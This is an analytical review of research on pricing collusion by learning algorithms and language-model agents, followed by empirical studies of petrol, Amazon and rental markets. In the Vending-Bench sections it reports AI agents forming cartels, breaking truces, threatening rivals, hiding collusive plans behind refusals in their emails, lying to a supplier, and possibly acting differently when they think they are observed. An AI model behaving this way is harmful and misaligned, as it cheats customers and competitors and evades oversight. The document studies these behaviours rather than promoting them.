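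Fish and colleagues also tried a gentler instruction, adding to their second prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the addition. They had expected rational sellers to charge less. But a mild preference for early profit could still leave the discount factor far above 0.39, and theory would then predict no change. The agents also wrote about price wars more often than before, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

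### Unequal information

In another condition, Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents. Prices settled at 1.58, only 7 per cent above the competitive level. Their theory here resembles Stigler's account of secret price cuts. Suppose a seller's rival notices a cut with probability ρ. In the same notation as before, the patience condition becomes

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{D}-\pi^{C}}{\pi^{D}-\pi^{C}+\rho\,(\pi^{C}-\pi^{N})}$$

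When ρ is 1, this is the ordinary condition. As ρ falls, the expected punishment shrinks and the threshold discount factor rises. For the monopoly price in this market, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices a price cut, 0.56 if it notices half the time and 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could therefore sustain the monopoly price as long as the chance of detection was at least about 3 per cent.

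The chance of detecting undercutting was probably not so low, because demand in the experiment isn't random. A seller that kept its price fixed and saw its sales drop could work out that the other had undercut it. In the detailed run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices picked 1.60 early and stayed there, ignoring the other's attempts to raise the price. The better-informed agent then settled at 1.55. The result agrees with the direction of the theory, but the simpler explanation seems to be that one agent never joined in raising the price, rather than that it failed to detect undercutting.

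Bichler and colleagues found that the information sellers receive has a large effect on prices, even when both receive the same kind. They started with a setup like Fish and colleagues', in which the model names a price every round after seeing the full price history. In the logit market, this produced prices near the monopoly level. Having the model choose from a fixed list of prices, or give a probability for each price on the list, made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the history with a summary, cut the price rise roughly in half. When they combined all of these changes and consulted the model only every 50 rounds, prices ended 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

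The contrast was greater in their other market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller serves everyone. Most standard learning programs reach competitive prices there, though learners that see only their own results can take millions of rounds. Agents with the full history kept prices so high that customers got 15 per cent of the available benefit, compared with 95 per cent when agents gave probabilities based on summaries of their own results. An audit of only the underlying model would miss this difference.

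The second kind of agent can still appeal to a seller. Against four standard learning programs, it earned 71 to 72 per cent of total profits over 2,000 rounds by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. A firm might therefore adopt a language model for its speed rather than because it raises prices.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient agents. They report prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five, and conclude that the classical prediction holds. But they measured every case against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, so prices in the larger markets were considerably further above the competitive level than reported.

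| Patient agents | Price reached | Rise as reported | Competitive price for that number | Rise above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three agents reached exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, 2.00, though this may be partly luck because 2.00 is also a round number. With five agents, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so typical prices were probably higher.

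Collusion did weaken with more than three sellers, but the number at which this happens depends on the model. Lee's four Claude agents took most of the monopoly gain. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues with identical products, three agents with full histories repeatedly undercut each other before prices recovered, while four kept prices at the ceiling from round 74.

### Why the seller that leads prices up earns less

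When Lee put two models into one market, the sellers that had done least to raise prices received most of the gains from high prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before largely levelling off. Because Gemini started and ended with the highest prices, its presence usually raised final prices across the market.

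In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Under the logit formula, a seller that charges 0.06 less than another attracts 27 per cent more customers at a margin only 7 per cent smaller, so it earns about 18 per cent more. The DeepSeek sellers earned 87 per cent of the possible gain from collusion and the Gemini sellers 59 per cent. The Gemini sellers could have closed this gap by matching the lower price, but by then they rarely reacted to being undercut.

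Economists have long described this pattern among human firms, in which a price leader holds the price up and loses customers to followers who charge slightly less. In Lee's two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT, whose price kept drifting to the less profitable side of its rivals' prices. With one seller of each kind, Claude earned more than DeepSeek, and Gemini still earned less than either.

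Leading was still reasonable, since Gemini's 59 per cent was far better than the 24 per cent that sellers took when all four used DeepSeek. The leader does worse than its followers but better than it would in a market without a leader. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts. The agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less than the other and earned more.

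Bichler and colleagues call a recurring version of this *anchor-and-harvest*. One agent keeps returning to a high price, the anchor, and sellers occasionally harvest the market by charging less. In one run with identical products, an agent with the full price history stayed at the price ceiling of 0.36 for the last 100 rounds. Its rival, which gave probabilities for a list of prices, matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less. The rival took all the customers when it was lower and half when they tied, so it earned two thirds of the profit. Total profit was 98 per cent of the monopoly level.

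When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, prices moved in cycles. The first agent repeatedly raised its price and the second followed at a lower price, until the first briefly cut its price to win back customers. The average price was lower, at 0.26, but still well above the competitive range, and the second agent earned 71 per cent of the profit. Hiding prices from one seller therefore doesn't guarantee competition if the other keeps setting a high price for it to follow. These are single runs, and in a similar pairing with GPT-5.6 Terra the roles were reversed.

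Neither pattern is necessarily an equilibrium. A seller that always stayed one step below the anchor would have earned more in those 100 rounds if the other agent had not reacted.

### Whether diversity breaks collusion

If high prices depend on sellers making decisions in similar ways, such prices should be less likely when sellers use different software. Experiments have produced conflicting results on this, partly because they vary different things.

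| What differs between sellers | Study | When sellers are alike | When they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Keppo and colleagues | 22% above competitive | 10% |
| Access to rival's prices | Keppo and colleagues | 22% | 7% |
| Model size (32 or 14 billion parameters) | Keppo and colleagues | 22% | 21% |
| Language model or Q-learning | Keppo and colleagues | 22% | 2% to 8%, never settled |
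| Wording of the prompt | Fish and colleagues | Above competitive with either prompt | Above competitive |
| Provider of the model | Lee | Average index 0.40 | Average index 0.31 |
| How sellers deploy the model | Bichler and colleagues | High or competitive, depending on the setup | High with two sellers, near competitive with three |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile and suggest that authorities encourage competitors to use different algorithms. Lee concludes that mixing models does not in itself reduce collusion, since the gap between 0.40 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different things. In the two main tests by Keppo and colleagues, the sellers had different goals or different information, which changes how much each can gain from a price cut or find out about one. Lee's sellers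 differed only in the model that chose the price. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the size of the model, prices hardly moved, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle.

Individual combinations of models in Lee's study varied far more than the averages. Gemini and Claude together had an index of 0.92, higher than either model alone, while Claude and DeepSeek had 0.33, below the average of their separate markets. With one seller from each provider, the index was 0.02, and half the runs ended near the competitive outcome. That result seems to support Cao and Hu's theoretical prediction that sellers with different AI providers will compete more.

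But the four-provider market included GPT, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop almost any market from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Without GPT, the index averaged 0.58 for markets with one model and 0.66 for markets with two. Lee did not test three providers without GPT, so the low prices in the four-provider market could be due to one erratic model rather than diversity. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired models from different providers in a market like that of Lin and colleagues. The mixed pairs divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

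Experiments that pair language models with other kinds of software also give mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a common price, and they describe this as a complete breakdown of collusion. Yet when the Q-learning program kept learning, the lower of the two final prices was 8 per cent above the competitive price, a larger margin than in the unequal-information case that they classed as medium collusion. Bichler and colleagues matched a language model with a crude rule that raises its price after every sale and lowers it after every failure to sell. The model copied the rule's price from the third round, so both kept selling and raising their prices until they reached the ceiling in round 21.

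Customers can also be badly off even after prices fall. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31. Unequal patience lowered this to 2.00 and unequal information to 2.09, but both prices were still above the monopoly price of 1.93. Each test had only five runs, but the results suggest that what restrains one model may not restrain another.

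Several of the results come from small or cheap models. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to go out of date quickly, and GPT-5.2's uneven results with a prompt that had worked well with GPT-4 suggest that a more capable model doesn't necessarily collude better. The markets are also simple. Costs never change, no new seller enters, and demand follows one formula. Fish and colleagues added small random changes in demand and found the same pattern, but none of these experiments included the large swings in demand that make a secret price cut hard to detect. Most of the studies also use the same published logit market, which may have been in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues chose their own numbers partly for that reason.

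Even where diversity lowers prices, sellers may have good reason to get rid of it. In the unequal-information run, the agent that could see its rival's prices earned about 12 per cent more than the other, so the other agent's owner would want the same data. If both had it and settled at 1.80, as two fully informed agents usually did, each would earn more than even the better-informed seller had before, so unequal information protects customers only as long as something stops the sellers from sharing it.

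## Experiments with language models that can message one another

Rivals that can exchange messages don't have to guess which high price the others would accept, but each still gains by undercutting the rest. The lysine cartel held only after its members added sales quotas and a rule that made cheating unprofitable. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has run simulated markets in which language models can email their competitors. The models have often agreed on prices, but their agreements tend to fail when one model undercuts the others.

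### One simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, searches online for wholesalers and bargains with them by email. Its sales depend on its prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers write in for refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the model that profit is its primary goal and that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

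Vending-Bench Arena places several of these machines at the same location, each with its own agent. The agents can email each other, trade goods and, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, send each other money. Andon Labs scores each agent separately. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms. They could also complain to management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got the same automatic reply and that nobody intervened.

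This market differs from the logit markets of the earlier experiments in two ways that affect collusion. First, customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so the market is close to the textbook case of identical products, where a seller that undercuts by a cent takes nearly all the trade. Second, the year ends on a date that everyone knows. On the last day nobody can punish a price cut, so every seller should cut. If they all expect that, the threat of punishment isn't credible the day before either, and so on back to the first day. Sellers who reasoned this way would never form a cartel. Until the end approaches, though, sellers have good reason to be patient, because a dollar earned in the first week counts as much as one earned in the last.

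### The cartels of early 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the arena in early 2026. It recruited all three of its competitors, according to the website Claude World, and they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the model's comment when the price of water rose: "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup when they were badly short of stock.

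Its successor Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation's rules allowed price coordination, and accepted a rival's offer. It then raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent. A typical human cartel overcharged by less, 16 to 25 per cent, but those cartels generally lasted for years. Opus 4.8 wrote that "the collusion held perfectly" only a few iterations after raising its prices. If an iteration is one message, that was probably within a simulated day, since a year of 3,000 to 6,000 messages averages eight to sixteen a day.

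Opus 4.8 tried to make its agreements last. When one seller cut its prices, Opus 4.8 asked it to restore them and warned that a price war would ruin that seller first, because Opus 4.8 and another member of the agreement had larger reserves. Opus 4.8 frequently threatened rivals like this. GPT-4 agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues also wrote about avoiding price wars, but only in private plans that their rivals could not read.

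High prices in these runs don't always indicate a cartel. Opus 4.8 also charged far more than its competitors for Coke and kept the price high after sales stopped, describing this as "premium positioning". It finished behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the older Opus 4.7.

Collusion increased again with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in separate internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is only suggestive, because a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels.

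In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which may partly explain its proposals, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as large. If all these figures come from similar runs, Fable 5 wrote at least twelve times as many emails about coordination as Opus 4.8 but formed only about twice as many cartels, so the number of proposals is a poor guide to how much collusion takes place.

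Counting agreements can also miss collusion. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which Fable 5 looked like an honest competitor in its emails, turning down an invitation with the words "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

Fable 5 proposed cartels but earned the least of the three models in the arena. Lee's price leaders also earned less than the sellers that followed them. But Fable 5 was well behind Opus 4.7 even when it ran a machine with no competitors, so it may just have been worse at running the business.

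### A price floor undercut by one cent

The July round had six games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out within days at a profit, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

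Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it cut its price to $2.14 as well. Inc. Russia reports that Sol then complained to the management about Opus 5 and asked for a fine or disqualification, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

The cut was tempting because a seller could gain far more on the first day than it would lose on each day after the others matched its price. Suppose customers buy 100 bottles a day, split evenly when prices are equal, and otherwise all go to the cheapest machine. A seller that keeps to the floor earns 65 cents on a third of the bottles, or $21.67 a day. If it alone charges $2.14, it earns 64 cents on all of them, or $64. Once the others match the new price, it earns $21.33 a day, only 34 cents less than under the agreement. At that rate, it would take 127 days to lose the $42.33 gained on the first day.

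In this market, matching a price cut therefore barely punishes the seller that made it. A price war that pushed drinks down to cost would have wiped out the gain from the cut in two days. So a cartel could have lasted if its members had predicted a war and ignored the problem of the last day. Sol either predicted a milder reaction or did not plan that far ahead. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a rival would go to $2.13 instead of stopping at $2.14.

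Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game. Some set minimum prices and others divided the products between the sellers, and it planned to undercut its partners on the most profitable products while still negotiating with them. It wasn't necessarily the least reliable partner, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. But together the three models broke an average of more than two truces per game, which is a poor record for cartels that could last at most a year.

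The vending agents could trade and transfer money, so they could have adopted a buy-back rule like the lysine producers', but Sol's price floor relied only on a promise.

Opus 5 found a more promising way to control its rivals' prices when it sold them goods wholesale. It offered them discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened those that refused with a price war. A price war is expensive for everyone in it. Withdrawing a discount costs the supplier much less, so rivals have more reason to believe that threat. Fable 5 had planned something similar in June, writing of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The method would fail once the rival found another wholesaler, but until then it could keep prices high without relying on promises.

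### What the agreements were worth

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next round, four arena games played in September between new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Each model also ran a machine with no competitors nearby, which allows a rough check of whether the July cartels earned their members anything. If cartels had kept prices high for much of the year, the July models should have held on to more of their solo earnings when competing than the September models did.

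| Model | Round | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena | Arena as a share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July, with cartels | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July, with cartels | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September, no cartels | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September, no cartels | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | September, no cartels | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |

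If anything, the July models ended with less money than the models in the other round. Kimi K3, the third July model, finished with only about $3,200 in the arena. The comparison is crude, because different models played in the two rounds and a final balance also reflects how well a model bargains with suppliers and keeps its machine stocked. A cartel that raised prices for a few weeks could easily go unnoticed in these balances, but one that doubled the sellers' margins for most of the year would probably show. Most likely, the July agreements were numerous but brief, and cost customers far less than one would expect from the number of proposals.

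Human cartels lasted far longer on average than the vending agents' agreements. Many human cartels also broke up early, so some of the difference may come from comparing new cartels with ones that survived long enough to be studied. After 1993, the lysine producers learned from a failed agreement and tried again with better rules, but the vending agents had no time to do this.

### Objections to the evidence

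The most obvious weakness of the arena results is the small number of games, with five in June, six in July and four in September. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers accept that the results are observations more than a basis for ranking models. Even so, the July and September results differ clearly. All six July games had a cartel and none of the four September games did. If cartels were equally likely in both rounds, the chance of all six falling in July would be 1 in 210. Something changed between the two rounds, but since all three models were new, it's unclear which of them made the difference. One unwilling seller may be enough to stop a cartel when customers buy whatever is cheapest.

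The prompt's only goal is money. It does not mention the law or customers' interests, though a company deploying such an agent could add both. But the prompt can't fully explain the collusion, because Opus 5.5 and its rivals did not collude in the same test. The goal of a high balance is also fairly close to what a real firm wants.

The prompt may have contributed more to the broken promises than to the cartels. TechRepublic describes the agents' mission as making more money than the other models. The only goal in the published instructions is a high balance, but an agent that expects to be ranked might treat the year as a contest. A cartel that raises everyone's profit equally doesn't improve an agent's rank, but the agent can gain a good deal by drawing the others into a cartel and then undercutting them. Real shops care mainly about their own profit, so agents working for them might keep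 agreements longer than these did.

The simulation also did not punish price-fixing, and some of the models' reasoning suggests that a penalty would have mattered. Opus 4.8 turned down one proposal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs found that when this model declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. A model that refuses only out of fear could be expected to collude when it thinks nobody is watching. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

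Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar agreements anyway. Sol's complaint to the management is another reason for doubt. Leniency programmes depend on cartel members reporting the cartel, but Sol reported a rival for cutting its price, so an enforcer that acted on the complaint would have protected the cartel.

The broadest objection to these experiments is that the models may not believe the situations are real. Fable 5 considered leaving a refund unpaid "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Opus 4.8 often showed similar awareness of being in a simulation. According to Futurism, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that current models have "a pretty good grasp on their situation". A model that fixes prices in a game might refuse to do so in a real shop, just as people who bluff at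 poker don't necessarily cheat their customers.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can do this reliably. His point is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but it is not evidence that the models would collude in a real market.

Fable 5's behaviour fits the objection only in part. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it, although the insurer, like the customers, was simulated. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. In one run, Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price-fixing agreement under the name "market stabilization".

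Awareness of a test could also make a model behave better. Vending-Bench and its cartels had been in the news for months by September, and a model that recognised the set-up might refuse to collude because it expected someone to read its messages. Opus 5.5 did lie in other dealings. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. Its thirty refusals to collude may therefore not show how it would behave in a real shop, just as Opus 5's cartels may not show how Opus 5 would.

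## Evidence from markets where pricing software is in use

Researchers studying real markets usually don't know the competitive price or which program sets each price, as they do in experiments. They can see prices, but they have to work out which sellers use software and then explain any increase they find. Explaining the increase is the hardest part, because good software predicts demand better than a shopkeeper does, and a seller that expects a busy weekend may charge more whether or not its rivals compete. Economists have tried to separate this effect from weaker competition using German petrol prices, Amazon listings and American rents.

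### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change to a government office almost immediately. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol, and apps show them the reported prices. But stations can see the same data, so none can cut its price in secret. In Stigler's theory, secret price cuts were the main obstacle to collusion.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after self-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. Their long working paper of December 2020 covers 16,027 stations from 2016 through 2018.

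Stations and software companies don't disclose which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing habits had suddenly changed. They tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible break and chose the week with the largest difference between before and after. A single break could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if two of the three measures broke within four weeks of each other.

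The researchers classified 3,323 stations, about a fifth of the total, as adopters, and more than half of these changed in the spring or summer of 2017. At stations where the number of price changes shifted abruptly, it rose from six a day to nine. Reaction time fell from 64 minutes to 54 at stations where that measure changed abruptly. Some of these stations probably had no new software. The Danish company a2i Systems told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, although a German trade magazine had described its product as available that summer.

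Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors. If a station buys software because its margins are under pressure, a simple comparison will understate the software's effect on margins. That comparison showed almost no effect. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software or train staff to use it, and it has little reason to base that decision on conditions at one station. Margins that rise with predicted adoption are therefore better evidence that the software raised them.

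By this method, adoption raised the average margin over the wholesale price by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 per cent. Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising the version accepted for publication, report an increase of about 15 per cent. That version used four signs of adoption, including how strongly a station's prices responded to crude oil prices and to the weather.

A weakness of the method is that a brand changing its pricing policy nationwide in 2017 could have produced both the breaks and the higher margins without any software. Predicting adoption from local broadband quality instead gave similar, somewhat larger effects, which makes this explanation less likely. But the broadband data were too coarse to use for pairs of neighbouring stations, which provided the most important result.

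| Postcodes with two stations | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One station adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both adopted | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both adopted, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both adopted, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | about 0 to 2.4 |
| Both adopted, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by about 38 per cent when both adopted pricing software, but did not clearly change when only one did. Better forecasting can't easily explain this difference, because a station should gain from forecasting demand well even if its neighbour does not. A change in the wholesale price of petrol can't easily explain it either, because the researchers had already subtracted that price when calculating margins. The published study extends the result to postcodes with three stations, where margins rose only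 if all three adopted the software.

Assad and colleagues also found that margins rose by 0.9 cents at stations with a competitor in their postcode and by 0.3 cents at those without, though the second increase was not clearly different from zero. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 cents given the uncertainty in the second estimate, and many of the stations without a competitor in their postcode had one just across the boundary. The researchers report similar results when they define a market as a circle of one kilometre instead.

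So the evidence that competition softened depends mainly on the two-station markets, and both stations adopted in only about 100 of them. The estimated increase in margins has also changed between versions. It was 28 per cent in an August 2020 version by Assad, almost 40 in Clark and Ershov's summary, and 30 in the notice for a 2024 talk at MSI, a marketing research institute. These are all large increases, but the margin is a small part of what drivers pay. The 2020 estimate for the pump price is an extra 4 cents on €1.35, or 3 per cent.

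Once both stations had adopted pricing software, the chance that one responded to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price increases. The station that usually charged more also seems to have stopped undercutting the cheaper one, which it had previously done on about three days a month. A station gains almost nothing from a price cut that its rival matches within five minutes, whereas a vending agent that cut its price had all the customers for a day.

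The rise in margins could come from learned collusion or from fast software following a fixed formula, as in Brown and MacKay's model. Assad and colleagues argue for learning because margins took about a year to rise, whereas a fixed formula should have an effect at once. The delay could also come from owners adjusting the settings, but one software company reported that 80 to 90 per cent of owners keep the defaults. However, only early adopters appear in the data for more than a year after adoption, and they may differ from other stations.

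Owners can also stop using pricing software that doesn't pay. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose to let a program set their prices. Prices were higher at first when participants had this option, but fell in later games. Participants overrode the program or undercut others who relied on it, which discouraged further adoption. There was only limited evidence that the program raised prices. A petrol station that adopts alone seems to gain nothing, which may be one reason so few local markets had two adopters.

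### Sellers on Amazon

Many online sellers use a repricer, a program that doesn't learn but follows a fixed rule, such as charging slightly less than the cheapest rival. In 2016, Chen and co-authors found Amazon sellers using such programs by looking for prices that closely followed a target, such as the lowest price for the same product.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after sellers started using a repricer. The new users cut their prices by about 17 per cent, and market prices fell by almost 10 per cent. Some sellers may have started using the software because a low-priced competitor had appeared, in which case the software did not cause the whole fall. But rules that undercut competitors would be expected to lower prices, since two such rules will drive the price down until one reaches its floor.

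Repricing companies responded by adding a reset, which regularly raises the price to encourage competitors to follow. Suppose two sellers offer an identical item that costs each of them 10, and buyers will pay up to 20. The sellers take turns setting a price 1 below the other's, and after each turn one customer buys from the cheaper seller. The first seller's repricer also has a reset, so it returns to 20 whenever it would otherwise have to charge less than 14.

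| Move | Seller that moves | New price | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resetter | 20 | Undercutter sells at 13 |
| 2 | Undercutter | 19 | Undercutter sells at 19 |
| 3 | Resetter | 18 | Resetter sells at 18 |
| 4 | Undercutter | 17 | Undercutter sells at 17 |
| 5 | Resetter | 16 | Resetter sells at 16 |
| 6 | Undercutter | 15 | Undercutter sells at 15 |
| 7 | Resetter | 14 | Resetter sells at 14 |
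| 8 | Undercutter | 13 | Undercutter sells at 13 |

Then the resetter returns to 20 and the cycle repeats. Customers pay 15.63 on average, although the sellers undercut each other at every move except the reset. Over the eight moves, the undercutter earns 27 and the resetter 18. The resetter gives up two sales in a row to bring the price back up, so it earns less than its rival, as the price leaders did in Lee's experiment with language models. Without the reset, the price would fall to about 10 and both sellers would earn almost nothing.

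Musolff models the same pairing. One seller only undercuts, down to a floor, while the other chooses the top and bottom of its cycle to maximise its profit. The equilibrium is a price cycle, and the undercutter doesn't have to agree to anything or even know that its rival resets. In the model, prices fall when repricers first spread but later rise substantially, and with some pairs of programs the average price reaches the monopoly level. In the data, resets do lead competitors to raise their prices. The model's long-run forecast is much less certain, because it assumes that sellers keep switching to whichever rule is most profitable and that nobody intervenes.

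The rule itself shows what a reset is for, so no statistical test is needed to establish its purpose. For the same reason, a reset isn't algorithmic collusion in the strict sense, in which programs reach high prices that nobody designed them to reach. Sellers can come across the idea as ordinary business advice. In another experiment, reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants designed a repricer with the help of a chat assistant, whose opening tips included resetting the price to the maximum when it would otherwise fall too low.

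Coordination by pricing software does not always make customers worse off. Online sellers also bid for advertising, and if their software holds down these bids, the sellers' costs fall and they may charge less. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that heavier use of algorithms was associated with relatively lower prices where customers found it harder to search for alternatives.

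### Rented flats in the United States

American landlords have used pricing software since about 2005. Before RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, most adopters used either LRO or RealPage's competing product, YieldStar. The software recommends rents using data from inside and outside the landlord's business. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that this reduced competition.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information on adoption than the researchers who studied petrol. They collected it by hand from old industry surveys, press releases and the social media profiles of management companies, and matched it to rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used the software.

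Pricing software could change rents in two ways. Under responsive pricing, it helps a landlord keep up with the market. Under coordination, it recommends the rents that would maximise its users' combined profit. In a boom, both lead to higher rents and more empty flats than at buildings without the software. The two can be distinguished in a recession, when a responsive landlord cuts rents quickly and fills the building.

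| Comparison | Responsive pricing predicts | Coordination predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters and others in recession, 2008–2010 | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Lower rents, fuller buildings |
| Adopters and others in recovery, 2014–2016 | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Adopters with more neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move together | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

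The recession result is strong evidence that the software made rents more responsive, and in those years it made flats cheaper. The last row also points to coordination, because the effect appeared only among neighbours using the same software, and neighbours using the competing product made no clear difference. But if the software had spread most in neighbourhoods where costs were rising, rents there would have risen and occupancy fallen even without coordination.

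Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test to account for costs. They first estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings. From this they calculated the markup each landlord would want if it competed, and the markup it would want if it coordinated with other users of its software. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's marginal cost. The test then uses a factor that should affect markups but not costs. A simple example would be the number of nearby buildings that use the same software. If landlords coordinate but the researcher assumes that they compete, the calculated cost will rise with the number of such neighbours, even though a neighbour's software doesn't make a flat more expensive to run.

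Before the 2017 purchase, the test supported coordination among users of each product, but not between users of different products. For the merged company, the result was not statistically significant. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra markup at $25 per flat per month in 2019. Across about 4.2 million affected flats, that is $1.26 billion a year, less than the paper's total of about $1.5 billion.

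The test doesn't show how coordination came about, and Calder-Wang and Kim say explicitly that they detected no act of coordination. It also depends on having the right model of demand and a factor unrelated to cost. Landlords may also pool data and learn more about demand from it, which can change prices even if they still compete. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues' preliminary paper *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026) aims to separate this information effect from collusion.

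The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that coordination through pricing software cost tenants in affected flats $70 a month, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. RealPage complained that the Council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

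The Council assumed coordination and calculated what it would cost. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes two numbers from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. If one building raises its rent by 1 per cent, it loses 4.79 per cent of its tenants, but if all buildings do so together, they lose only 1.93 per cent. The Council placed the software's users between these two figures according to their share of the market. By the standard rule for a profit-maximising seller,

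$$\frac{p-c}{p} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

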